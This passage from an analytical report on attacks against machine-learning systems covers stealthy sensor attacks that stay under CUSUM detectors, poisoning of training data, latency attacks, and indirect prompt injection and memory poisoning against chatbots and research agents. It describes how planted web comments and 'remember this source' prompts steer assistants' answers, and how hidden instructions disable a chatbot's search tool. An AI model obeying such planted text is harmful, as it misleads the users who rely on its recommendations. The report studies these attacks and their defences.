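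This result limits the fourth premise. The errors in *c* can be as large as the attacker likes and still pass the residual test, so even a large change can go undetected if it agrees with everything the detector compares. Small errors may still be safer for the attacker, because an experienced operator might question an absurd estimate even when no alarm has gone off.

The attack is also hard to carry out. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only at control centres. Many of the meters are in protected buildings. The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of attacks based on it.

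Cárdenas and colleagues added a detector with a memory. They simulated a chemical reactor that normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. A CUSUM for each sensor added up the absolute residuals, minus a small allowance *b* per reading for ordinary error, and raised an alarm when the sum passed a threshold τ. They assumed an attacker who knew the model and all the settings, and compared three ways of staying below the threshold:

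- A surge attack does as much damage as possible at once until the sum reaches the threshold, then makes only the small changes that keep it there.
- A bias attack adds the same small error to every reading.
- A geometric attack starts with very small errors and makes them grow, so that most of the damage comes at the end.

A bias attack can last for *n* readings if each error is at most τ/*n* + *b*. With the settings Cárdenas and colleagues chose for the pressure sensor, τ = 10,000 and *b* = 4.1 kPa, this allows an error of 14.1 kPa for 1,000 readings or 5.1 kPa for 10,000. The total error is 14,100 in the first case and 51,000 in the second. Unlike the total in the table, it has no maximum and keeps growing as the attack gets longer, because this attacker replaces the sensor's readings completely, which removes the noise that would otherwise cause chance alarms.

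But total error is a poor measure of danger for a reactor, because an error of 5 kPa might never bring the pressure near 3,000 kPa, however long it lasts. The geometric attacks were the most successful in the simulations. The surge attacks did little damage because the reactor responds slowly. By the time the detector's sum reached the threshold, the pressure was only beginning to change, and after that the attacker could make only tiny alterations. With the chosen thresholds, the detector missed the stealthy attacks, but the plant stayed within its safe limits.

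Cárdenas and colleagues also simulated denial of service, in which the controller stopped receiving readings and kept using the last one. In 20 runs with a 20-hour interruption, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. When an attacker who made no effort to hide replaced the pressure readings with the lowest possible value, the real pressure passed 3,000 kPa in under 20 hours. The researchers concluded that the plant's operator should spend money first on protecting the integrity of the sensors. This is sensible for that plant, which has slow dynamics and an unusually resilient design, but a process that needs correcting every second might fail during 20 hours without readings.

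In these experiments, the stealthy attackers adjusted their attacks to the detector. The usual score for a detector, the share of attacks it catches, is therefore uninformative, because an attacker who always stays below the threshold is never caught, whatever threshold the defender picks. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed measuring the damage that a detector permits. Their score compares the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time with the expected time between false alarms. The better detector permits less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms.

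They used this score to compare tests with and without a memory. A test that checks each residual separately lets the attacker introduce an error just below the threshold at every step of the attack. A CUSUM lets the attacker use up the threshold only once, after which the error at each step can be no larger than a small allowance. A test with a memory forces the attacker to make smaller changes, but Urbina and colleagues found that the vast majority of earlier studies had used tests without one.

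In an experiment at a room-sized water treatment plant, an attack made a tank's sensor report a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The tank would overflow if the gap reached 0.3 metres. A detector without memory could prevent this only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. A CUSUM detector, which keeps a running total of deviations, prevented the overflow with a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. That is still more than eight false alarms a day for one tank, which could be a heavy burden in a plant with hundreds of sensors.

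Ordinary tests can be misleading, as an experiment with the acidity of the water in the same plant shows. In a first round of trials, a linear model combined with a CUSUM detected every attack. But when a linear model faced an attacker who adapted to the detector, the attacker could lower the pH below 5, which damages the plant's filters, in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, the attacker still succeeded but needed more than five minutes.

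Some systems correct small, lasting changes by themselves. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attacker who tampered with the equipment that regulates a power grid's frequency. One type of controller responds to accumulated error as well as current error, so it corrected more strongly the longer the deviation lasted. The attacker could cause a large deviation for a short time, but an attack that stayed undetected had to fade to nothing. False sensor readings had lasting effects under both types of controller, presumably because the controller was then correcting the wrong number.

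### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Suppose an attacker adds a set *P* of poisoned examples to the training data. Let *f*ₚ be the model that training then produces, and let ℓ again be the loss. An attacker who wants to degrade the model and one who wants to steer it face different problems:

A degrading attack chooses the poison *P* to maximise Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*ₚ(*x*)) over ordinary cases. A steering attack chooses *P* to minimise Σ ℓ(*t*, *f*ₚ(*x*)) over the chosen targets, while keeping Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*ₚ(*x*)) over ordinary cases within ε of its value without poison.

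In the first problem, *y* is the correct answer and the attacker wants the model far from it. In the second, *t* is the answer the attacker wants for each target, such as "honest" for B's 20 payments. The margin ε is the attacker's guess at how much overall decline the defender will overlook. Both problems have two levels, because each choice of *P* leads to a new round of training that the attacker has to predict.

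The limit on ordinary cases represents the incentive argument, so an attacker with a one-off gain could set ε very high. The limit may also be impossible to meet. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that targeted attacks on linear regression also affect cases outside the target. A linear model has only one weight for each feature, so an attacker who changes a weight to misprice one house changes the estimates for many others. More flexible models probably make it easier to change the estimates for one group of similar cases alone.

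Poisoning gives even an attacker who wants to degrade a model a reason to hide. If the defender finds the poison before training, the defender can throw the data away and the attack achieves nothing. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues contrast this with denial of service and other aggressive attacks, which defenders often encounter when it is too late to intervene. They studied the first of the two problems, with the attacker trying to increase a regression model's error on all data, and added the risk of detection to the attacker's objective:

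> maximise α × (error on ordinary data) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values put more weight on stealth. The risk term depends on how far the poison lies from two lines parallel to the clean model's line, one residual standard deviation above it and one below. It is lowest when the poison lies along either line, within the normal scatter of the honest data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also rescaled both terms, because otherwise the risk term dominated and the poison jumped straight from extreme values to ordinary ones.

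The experiments tested the attack on four public datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The attacker knew the training data and the type of model but not which defence the victim used. The models were linear regression on all four datasets and neural networks on the loan and heart-disease data. The main defences were TRIM, which repeatedly keeps the training points the model fits best; Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors; and SEVER, which removes points with an unusually strong influence on the model.

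Without any defence, the model's error rose with α, so a stealthier attacker did less damage. But even at α = 1, some defences helped only when the share of poisoned data was low, for example below 15%, and made the model worse at higher shares. At α = 0.1, where stealth mattered most, most defences left the linear model with a larger error than it would have had undefended. When the poison looks ordinary, a defence that discards unusual points may remove clean data and keep the poison.

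A stealthy attacker also needs more points, because each inconspicuous point has less influence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that supplying them can take little effort when the data come from many sensors of the same make, because the sensors share the same weaknesses. Their argument is less convincing for data that the attacker would have to corrupt record by record. They also acknowledge that they assume a worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data in detail.

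They proposed their own defence, BayesClean, which uses Bayesian linear regression to give a range of plausible values for each prediction as well as a single best estimate. The width of the range depends on the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the model's weights. BayesClean discards training points that lie too far outside the range. If poisoned and honest data follow different patterns, the estimated noise increases and the range widens. Unlike TRIM, BayesClean can be used without knowing what share of the data is poisoned.

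In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it had been given their exact number. At that level, the poison had shifted the model so far that honest points could have larger errors than poisoned ones. BayesClean still removed the poison at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison and better than most when poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the data. DUTI, which relies on a small set of data known to be clean, also performed well except on the Boston house prices.

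BayesClean's advantage is clearest when an attacker controls a fifth or more of the training data, which is a large share for most systems. It was less reliable for neural networks, which sometimes performed worse with it than with no defence. The experiments all used attacks meant to raise the overall error, so they don't show how well BayesClean would protect a few chosen cases from an attacker who kept the overall error nearly constant.

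## How denial of service works against machine learning

An attacker can deny service by sending a system more requests than it can handle, or by making each request take far more computation than usual. An attacker can also poison training data so that a model's answers become too unreliable to use, or plant text on a web page that disables part of a chatbot. Each method leaves a different trace, so a monitor that detects one can miss another.

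### Flooding

Suppose the payment screen runs on one server and needs 40 milliseconds of computing for each payment. It can process 25 payments a second, and its usual 100,000 a day take up less than 5% of its capacity. If an attacker sends 50 requests a second, the queue grows by about 26 requests every second. After one minute, a new payment waits more than a minute for its verdict.

Request counts, queue lengths and waiting times rise quickly, and the company can see this without knowing which payments are fraudulent. Defenders of ordinary websites have faced the same problem for decades.

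### One input that causes extra work

In a latency attack, the input itself makes the model do more work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares this to older attacks in which a short text makes an ordinary program run at its slowest. The input can be normal in size and format, so filters that count requests or measure their size let it through.

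The amplification factor is the computing resources used to process the attacker's input, divided by the median for ordinary inputs of the same size and with the same settings. Size has to match because a long document takes longer to process than a short one. Amplification is possible only if the model's workload depends on what the input contains. A simple classifier does almost the same calculations for every payment, so an attacker can do little to increase its workload.

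According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples" in 2020 after observing that inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. Gu and colleagues report that sponge examples often increased language models' time and energy use about 30-fold, and that one raised a commercial translator's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

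Most of the effect on language models came from making them process and generate more tokens. The other mechanism relies on hardware that saves work by skipping multiplications by zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that an attacker can craft an image that produces fewer zeros inside the model, which cancels the saving. This effect seems weak, as a later study of image classifiers found an energy increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results.

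### Candidate boxes in object detection

An object detector finds and labels things in an image. It first proposes many candidate boxes, often several around the same car. Non-maximum suppression then keeps only the most confident box in each overlapping group. In the worst case, this step compares every pair of boxes, so 101 boxes require 5,050 comparisons and 19,000 require about 180 million.

Those are roughly the numbers of boxes before and after Groundswell, an attack that alters an image so that the detector proposes thousands of objects that aren't there. Total processing time rose much less, by a factor of about 2.7, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The attack was easy to notice, because the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With a milder version, the detector still found 64% of them and processing took 24.0 milliseconds.

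Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks of this type on 15 versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors. Their results suggest that the attacks are less practical than the original papers implied. An attack designed for one version or size of the model did not work on another. They also timed the suppression step on artificial sets of boxes and concluded that no achievable number of boxes would push it past a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

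On an ordinary processor, the delay depended on how many boxes the model could pass on. YOLOv5 allows 25,000, which was enough to delay the step by two seconds. YOLOv8 allows 8,000 and stayed under half a second.

### Generated and reasoning tokens

A language model generates tokens one at a time until it produces a token that marks the end or reaches a limit the operator set. Each extra token requires another step of computation, so an attacker can make the model do more computation by delaying the end marker.

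NMTSloth slows translation models by changing as little as one character of the input. Across three systems, processing on a CPU took between 85% and 3,153% longer. The researchers also found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than most translations need. If a normal translation has 20 tokens, a limit of 600 lets an attacker make the output up to 30 times longer. A reported slowdown can therefore depend as much on the operator's settings as on the attacker's skill.

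Reasoning models generate a long series of intermediate tokens before they answer, and attackers can make that series longer. In OverThink, the attacker puts decoy puzzles in public web content. A model that reads the page to answer an unrelated question also works on the puzzles, then answers the user correctly. The puzzles increased the reasoning work by up to 46 times.

Some published ratios make an attack's effect seem larger than it is. ReasoningBomb's prompts made models generate 286.7 times as many tokens as the prompts contained, but only six to seven times as many as the models generated for ordinary questions.

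The attacker also needs time and computing power. The Engorgio method took about 165 seconds on a high-end graphics processor to find one effective prompt for the model LLaMA-7B, and the attacker could then reuse that prompt. An attacker who can't see inside the model usually has to test many variants against it. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), another survey, points out that this search can take a very long time, partly because the target responds more slowly as the variants improve.

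### Correct answers that arrive late

The table lists attacks described by Gu and colleagues. The increases measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Reported increase | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack | Camera images | 28.4× processing time, on average | In a later test, the tracking score fell from 57.19 to 1.08 |
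| No-Skim | Input text | 2–3× computation | Same label |
| RA-ICA | Documents in a chatbot's knowledge base | Up to 13.1× tokens | Answers stayed intact |
| DrainCode | Documents used by a coding assistant | 3–10× output length | 95–99% pass rate on the code |
| OverThink | Public web content | Up to 46× reasoning work | Answers stayed correct |
| Beyond Max Tokens | Descriptions of an agent's tools | Up to 658× cost per query | Tasks still succeeded |

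An accuracy monitor would probably detect SlowTrack but miss the other five attacks. A monitor that recorded computing time or tokens per request could detect all six.

Suppose the payment screen uses a small, fast model for most payments and sends the uncertain 3% to a larger, slower one. An attacker alters some payments so that the screen sends 6% to the larger model, which still classifies them correctly. Recall stays at 90.0% and accuracy at 98.91%, but the larger model has to process twice as many payments.

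The measured slowdown also depends on the timing statistic. If 1% of requests take 100 times as long as the others, the average time roughly doubles, but the median stays the same until a queue forms. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles alongside the median, and measuring the delays other users experience.

Even a good timing monitor can't always distinguish an attack from a difficult request, because an image of a crowded street or a hard math question also takes longer to process. The monitor can detect that a request is slow, but an investigator has to find out why.

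### When a slow model becomes a failed system

A large amplification factor may have no practical consequences. Let *T* be the normal time for the whole process, *f* the share of that time spent in the stage under attack, and *A* the factor by which the attack slows that stage. If the stages run one after another, Gu and colleagues calculate the new total as

> *T* × (1 + *f*(*A* − 1))

The system misses a deadline *D* only if

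> *A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

Suppose a camera system takes 40 milliseconds per image, spends 10% of that time on non-maximum suppression, and has a deadline of 100 milliseconds. An attack must make that step take more than 16 times as long for the system to miss the deadline. A tenfold slowdown brings the total to only 76 milliseconds, but a twentyfold slowdown brings it to 116.

SlowTrack shows this dilution. It targets the tracker, the program that follows each detected object from one image to the next. The attack made the tracker 453.8 times slower on average, but the whole camera system became 28.4 times slower.

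Delays can also build up. In a later test of SlowTrack, false objects persisted between images until the tracker was following an average of 1,678 objects instead of about 20. Work can also build up in a server's queue. If a server is normally busy 60% of the time and an attacker makes 1% of its requests take 100 times as long, work arrives about 19% faster than the server can handle it. The queue keeps growing even though the number of requests hasn't changed.

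GateDrain exploited a queue in a system where a small model on a device sends images it is uncertain about to a larger model in the cloud. By making the small model uncertain about more images, the attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. The cloud model's workload only roughly doubled, but the system was already near capacity, so the 99th-percentile delay for other users grew by 2.26 to 12.8 times, depending on how requests arrived.

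A cap or time limit can prevent such a queue but may cause a different failure. AESOP attacks systems in which one model's output determines which other models run. When researchers added standard protections to one of these systems, it had to either process almost nothing or discard 96.7% of its data.

The outcome depends on what the system does when an answer is late. During an outage, a payment screen can release payments unchecked (fail open), which lets fraud through, or hold every payment (fail closed), which stops honest customers from paying. In driving simulations, SlowTrack, which delays a car's camera system, caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car that stopped safely whenever its camera system fell behind might avoid those crashes, but the attacker could then stop the car at will.

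### Availability poisoning

Label flipping is a simple way to make a model worse on all or most inputs. The attacker adds training examples with wrong labels, such as fraudulent payments marked as honest. Vassilev and colleagues warn that these examples may have to make up a large share of the training data. An attacker who knows the model and its data can calculate more damaging examples. An attacker who knows less can design them for a substitute model and hope that they also work on the real one.

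Researchers have also shown that an attacker who can't choose the labels can still damage a model by making carefully chosen changes to the examples.

Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning "usually detectable" because it causes a large decline in standard measures such as recall. If poisoning reduces the payment screen's recall from 90% to 80%, another 100 frauds get through each day, more than ten times the usual daily variation of about 9.5. The screen still responds at its normal speed, so monitoring response times would not reveal the attack.

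The company can only measure this decline once it learns which payments were fraudulent, and by then it may already have lost money. It also needs test data that the attacker hasn't corrupted. It is therefore better to stop the poisoning during training.

Poisoning can also raise a model's energy use while leaving its accuracy normal. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few updates during training can make a model use more energy on every later input. According to Gu and colleagues, controlling 5% to 15% of the updates raised energy use by up to 57% in simulations of specialised hardware, while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points.

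### The 2026 campaign to poison commercial models

In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages. The data include computer code with logic errors. The group hopes that AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages for training, will pick the data up. It says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

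A wider movement has grown since then. It aims to make future models less useful by feeding them false or corrupted material, according to TechRadar's August article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group about data poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August.

These activists want to deny service, because they hope to make the models worthless in general.

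Nobody appears to have measured an effect on a commercial model. AdNews reports that activists once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false statement that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is a single false answer, and the software may have taken it from a web page it retrieved, in which case the underlying model was undamaged.

Measuring the campaign's effect convincingly would require comparing models trained with and without the corrupted pages, or at least establishing how many of those pages reached a training set. Outsiders can rarely do either. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?"), a Russian summary of an article by the technology site MakeUseOf, says that companies clean their data before training and seldom comment on poisoning. The campaign may be having no effect, or one too small to distinguish from other changes in model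 quality, and the number of people who support it is not evidence either way.

### Injected text that disables a function

Indirect prompt injection can deny service without affecting the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe several methods that researchers have demonstrated. An attacker can hide a short instruction that makes the model finish a time-consuming task before it answers, which amounts to a latency attack. An attacker can also use a hidden instruction to tell a chatbot that it isn't allowed to use its search tool.

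Other instructions target the format of the output. An instruction might make the model replace letters with similar-looking characters from another alphabet, so that the next program in the chain can't read the text. It might also make the model begin each sentence with the end-of-text marker, which leaves the user with an empty answer.

The operator can spot long tasks from response times and can easily count empty answers. A disabled search tool is harder to notice because the chatbot may answer faster than usual. The operator could look for a drop in searches, but if only one web page carries the instruction, the drop may be visible only in conversations that used that page.

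### Defences and their limits

Rate limits restrict how many requests each user can send. They work well against a simple flood but poorly against an attacker who has many accounts or needs only a few requests that each take a lot of computation. The operator can limit computing time or tokens per user instead.

GateDrain tested this kind of defence. Per-user limits protected customers who had logged in, but an attacker with many identities could still overload the cloud model. Limiting the total work from users who hadn't logged in reduced the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. This is a form of load shedding, in which an overloaded system refuses some requests so that it can serve the rest. However, the system then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%.

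A cap on the work per request limits the damage from a latency attack even if nobody recognises the attack. Gu and colleagues stress that the cap has to come before the computation-heavy step. In one common version of YOLO, a setting limits how many boxes leave non-maximum suppression. Lowering it from 300 to 10 reduces the work for later stages, but the detector makes all its comparisons before the limit applies. For language models, a limit on output tokens also limits the work of generating them, because each token takes one step. Asking the model in its prompt to be brief does not guarantee a short output.

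Caps also affect honest users. A low limit on boxes can make a detector ignore real pedestrians in a crowd, and a low limit on tokens can cut off a long but legitimate answer. An attacker may also overload the whole system while staying below the cap at every stage.

Defenders can counter availability poisoning by sanitising the training data or making training more robust. Vassilev and colleagues describe a sanitisation method by Nelson and colleagues that tests each example and excludes it if adding it makes the model less accurate. Other methods remove examples that look unusual. To make training more robust, defenders can train several models and combine their predictions by voting, or add random noise during training so that a few wrong labels have less influence.

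None of these defences checks whether an answer is biased. Rate limits, caps and load shedding limit how much work the system does, and a biased answer takes no more work than an unbiased one. TrackShield, for example, caps the number of objects entering each stage of a tracker. It reduced tracking time under SlowTrack from 139.90 to 6.27 milliseconds but did not restore the tracker's accuracy.

Sanitisation examines the training data and may remove a steering attacker's examples if they look unusual or reduce overall accuracy. But suppose attacker B poisons the payment screen to pass 20 chosen fraudulent payments a day, and the company checks how each training example affects accuracy on 10,000 past payments. If none of those payments resembles B's fraudulent ones, the poisoned examples leave the measured accuracy unchanged, and Nelson's method keeps them.

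## Steering outputs through inputs, web pages and stored memory

An attacker can steer a system's outputs without changing its trained model. One way is evasion, which means disguising the input the model judges. Attackers can also steer applications built on language models through the web pages these applications read and the notes they may keep about a user between conversations.

### Evasion

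A fraudster who wants to get past the payment screen looks for the cheapest disguise that works:

> minimise cost(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = "honest"

Here *x* is the payment the fraudster wants to make, *x*′ is the disguised version, and the cost is whatever the fraudster gives up by disguising it.

Suppose the screen adds up points and holds any payment that reaches 5. It gives 0.3 points for every £100, 2 for a new account, 1.5 for a delivery address that doesn't match the card, and 1 for a payment made at night. A fraudster with a new account and a mismatched address tries to buy £600 of goods at night, which scores 6.3. Waiting until the afternoon lowers the score to 5.3. Also cutting the order to £400 lowers it to 4.7, so the payment passes, but the fraudster gets £200 less in goods. Using the cardholder's address would also have worked, but then the goods would go to the cardholder.

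Real screens use many more features, and a fraudster who doesn't know the weights has to find a disguise by trial and error. Each time a disguise fails, the screen holds the payment and staff may examine it. Once a disguise works, the fraudster can often reuse it until the company changes the screen.

The attack doesn't affect any other customer's verdict, because it leaves the function *f* unchanged. Comparing the running model with the company's approved copy would therefore show no difference, and reinstalling that copy would not stop the fraud.

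### Pages that a language model reads

Any web page that a chatbot retrieves becomes part of its input, so a planted page can affect everyone whose question leads to it.

The page may contain a hidden instruction, which is indirect prompt injection. It may also contain nothing but a false claim, such as a comment praising a product. The model then does its ordinary job of summarising its sources, and the product turns up in a summary, moves up a ranking or becomes a recommendation. A defence that stops models from obeying commands in web pages would leave such a claim in place. The answer stays fluent because the model writes all of it, and most of it usually still comes from genuine pages. (Some planted documents make a chatbot refuse to answer instead, which is closer to denial of service.)

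Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how well this works with short user comments. A deep-research agent is a program that splits a question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. An attacker can't predict those searches, but Zhang and colleagues found that searches on the same topic often return the same Reddit threads and YouTube videos. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software and restaurants, through three open systems. In each system, for at least 10 of the topics, at least one page that the public could contribute to came up for two or more questions. 404 Media covered the paper in June 2026 in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

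The researchers used software to intercept and alter the search results, without posting anything on the web. Whenever a chosen page appeared, the software added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract a search engine shows. The added words promoted an invented product or business. In one example, the agent listed several real Mexican restaurants in Austin and then recommended one that doesn't exist, citing the altered Reddit thread. In a second test, they added about 130 words to the end of full threads.

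| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the search returned the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports from those runs that mentioned the invented name | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All reports that mentioned it | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| All reports that mentioned it when three full threads were altered | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

The range in the second row, 38% to 51%, is a share of only those reports whose searches returned the altered snippet, though the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the generated reports. The third row, 22% to 37%, is a better estimate of how often the attack succeeds, and that is still a high rate for one sentence on one page.

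The snippet test assumes the search engine would show the attacker's words, which a real attacker can't arrange directly. The full-thread test avoids that assumption and puts the words at the end, the position least favourable to the attacker. Neither test measures how long a planted comment would survive moderation. Zhang and colleagues also chose topics on which people often rely on community advice, so the rates don't apply to web searches in general. When they tried a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, the agent recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

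Success also depended on the topic. Among runs that returned the altered snippet, the agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency investment at most 30% of the time.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, to write their reports, and newer models may be harder to fool. In one test, the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). The newest model in the test, Claude Fable 5, was the only one that consistently left the company out and explained why.

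Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* also found large differences between models. It tested nine models on shopping for Christmas presents. One of the ten listings for each present was a fake with a perfect rating and an implausibly low price. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway.

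Zhang and colleagues only counted citations in reports from commercial deep-research products, because attacking the products would have meant putting false content on the live web. Pages from sites such as Reddit and YouTube made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of OpenAI Deep Research's, so the two products may differ a lot in how exposed they are to such an attack.

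Simple filters didn't help much. One common defence discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, since some older attacks relied on garbled strings. The planted snippets were more fluent than ordinary comments, so this filter would tend to keep them and discard genuine comments. Zhang and colleagues also compared each successfully attacked report with a clean report on the same question. The two resembled each other more than clean reports on different questions within the same topic usually did. The difference in questions makes that baseline rather lenient, but the comparison does show that the attack left most of each report unchanged.

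Blocking the eight main user-content sites would keep out comments planted there. Blocking them lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. It also removes honest advice from people who have used the product.

### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

A planted page affects an answer only when a search returns it. Some assistants also have a memory of saved facts and preferences that they can draw on in later conversations. An attacker who gets a sentence into that memory can influence the answers one user gets until somebody deletes the sentence.

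Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) describes companies that promote themselves by planting instructions in the memory of AI assistants. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes the request for a summary that the visitor expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that as a preference, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button and asks for advice.

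Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs little skill to add one.

These figures count attempts and don't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the preference, or how many later recommendations changed. The post's example of a saved preference uses a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot.

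The count could also be too low, since people also come across such links outside email. But 31 companies are weak support for Microsoft's suggestion that the technique is "already widespread". Researchers could measure its effect by asking an assistant the same questions many times, with and without the saved preference, and comparing how often it recommends the company.

Users of many assistants can view their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft also advises security teams to search for links whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search should find copies of the known prompts, but a company could avoid it by rewording its prompt.

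### State propaganda in chatbot answers

Governments also have a motive to plant pages, but researchers disagree about how well this works. They mostly disagree about the Pravda network, hundreds of automated websites that spread Russian propaganda. People read few of its articles, which is one reason researchers suspect that its operators write for chatbots. Researchers call this "LLM (large language model) grooming".

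NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on the network's false stories in early 2025. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of responses, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). In January 2026, NewsGuard tested five false stories and found that chatbots repeated them as true half the time, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*. Because the second test used only five stories, the increase may reflect the choice of stories rather than a change in the chatbots.

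In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) instead attribute chatbots' references to Pravda sites to data voids, meaning questions on which few reliable pages exist. In what they describe as a small-scale analysis, they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sites and agreed with the false claims even less often. Nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered.

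Pplware also describes a test by the broadcaster France 24 that fits this explanation. Its journalists asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flight school. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian, which probably have fewer fact-checks available.

The number of articles seems to matter less than one might expect. The network has published more than 800,000 articles in German, but chatbots cited it in only 2 of 30 queries by the German broadcaster NDR, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. This sample is also small. If the queries were selected at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

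Larger or more recent audits give mixed results. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster and NewsGuard asked 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. They did better than traditional search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The audits used different stories and definitions of failure, so their percentages don't form a trend.

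The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can deliberately write about things that nobody else has covered. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC journalist created his own void by inventing a hot dog eating championship. He spent 20 minutes writing a web page that cited it and ranked him first among technology journalists. No other page was likely to contradict him, and according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, ChatGPT went on to tell other users that he was a champion.

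Attempts to steer a chatbot are often easier to establish than their effects. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes how an advertising firm used Israeli government money to build a website for a fake US think tank. The site published more than half a million words in nine days, reportedly to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. This is good evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

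An audit that counts false answers can't settle the dispute either. To find out whether the suspect pages caused those answers, researchers would need to repeat the questions with the pages removed from the search results, much as Zhang and colleagues compared reports with and without planted text. Any false answers that remained would have come from somewhere else. The evidence so far suggests that planted pages have the most influence when a chatbot's search returns few other pages on the topic. If so, publishing reliable pages on neglected questions may help as much as blocking propaganda sites.

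### Fake shops and the limits of inference

It can be hard to tell steering from poor source selection. In September 2026, for example, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands, including where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. About 9% of the 6,795 answers included a site that Podqi considered risky. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

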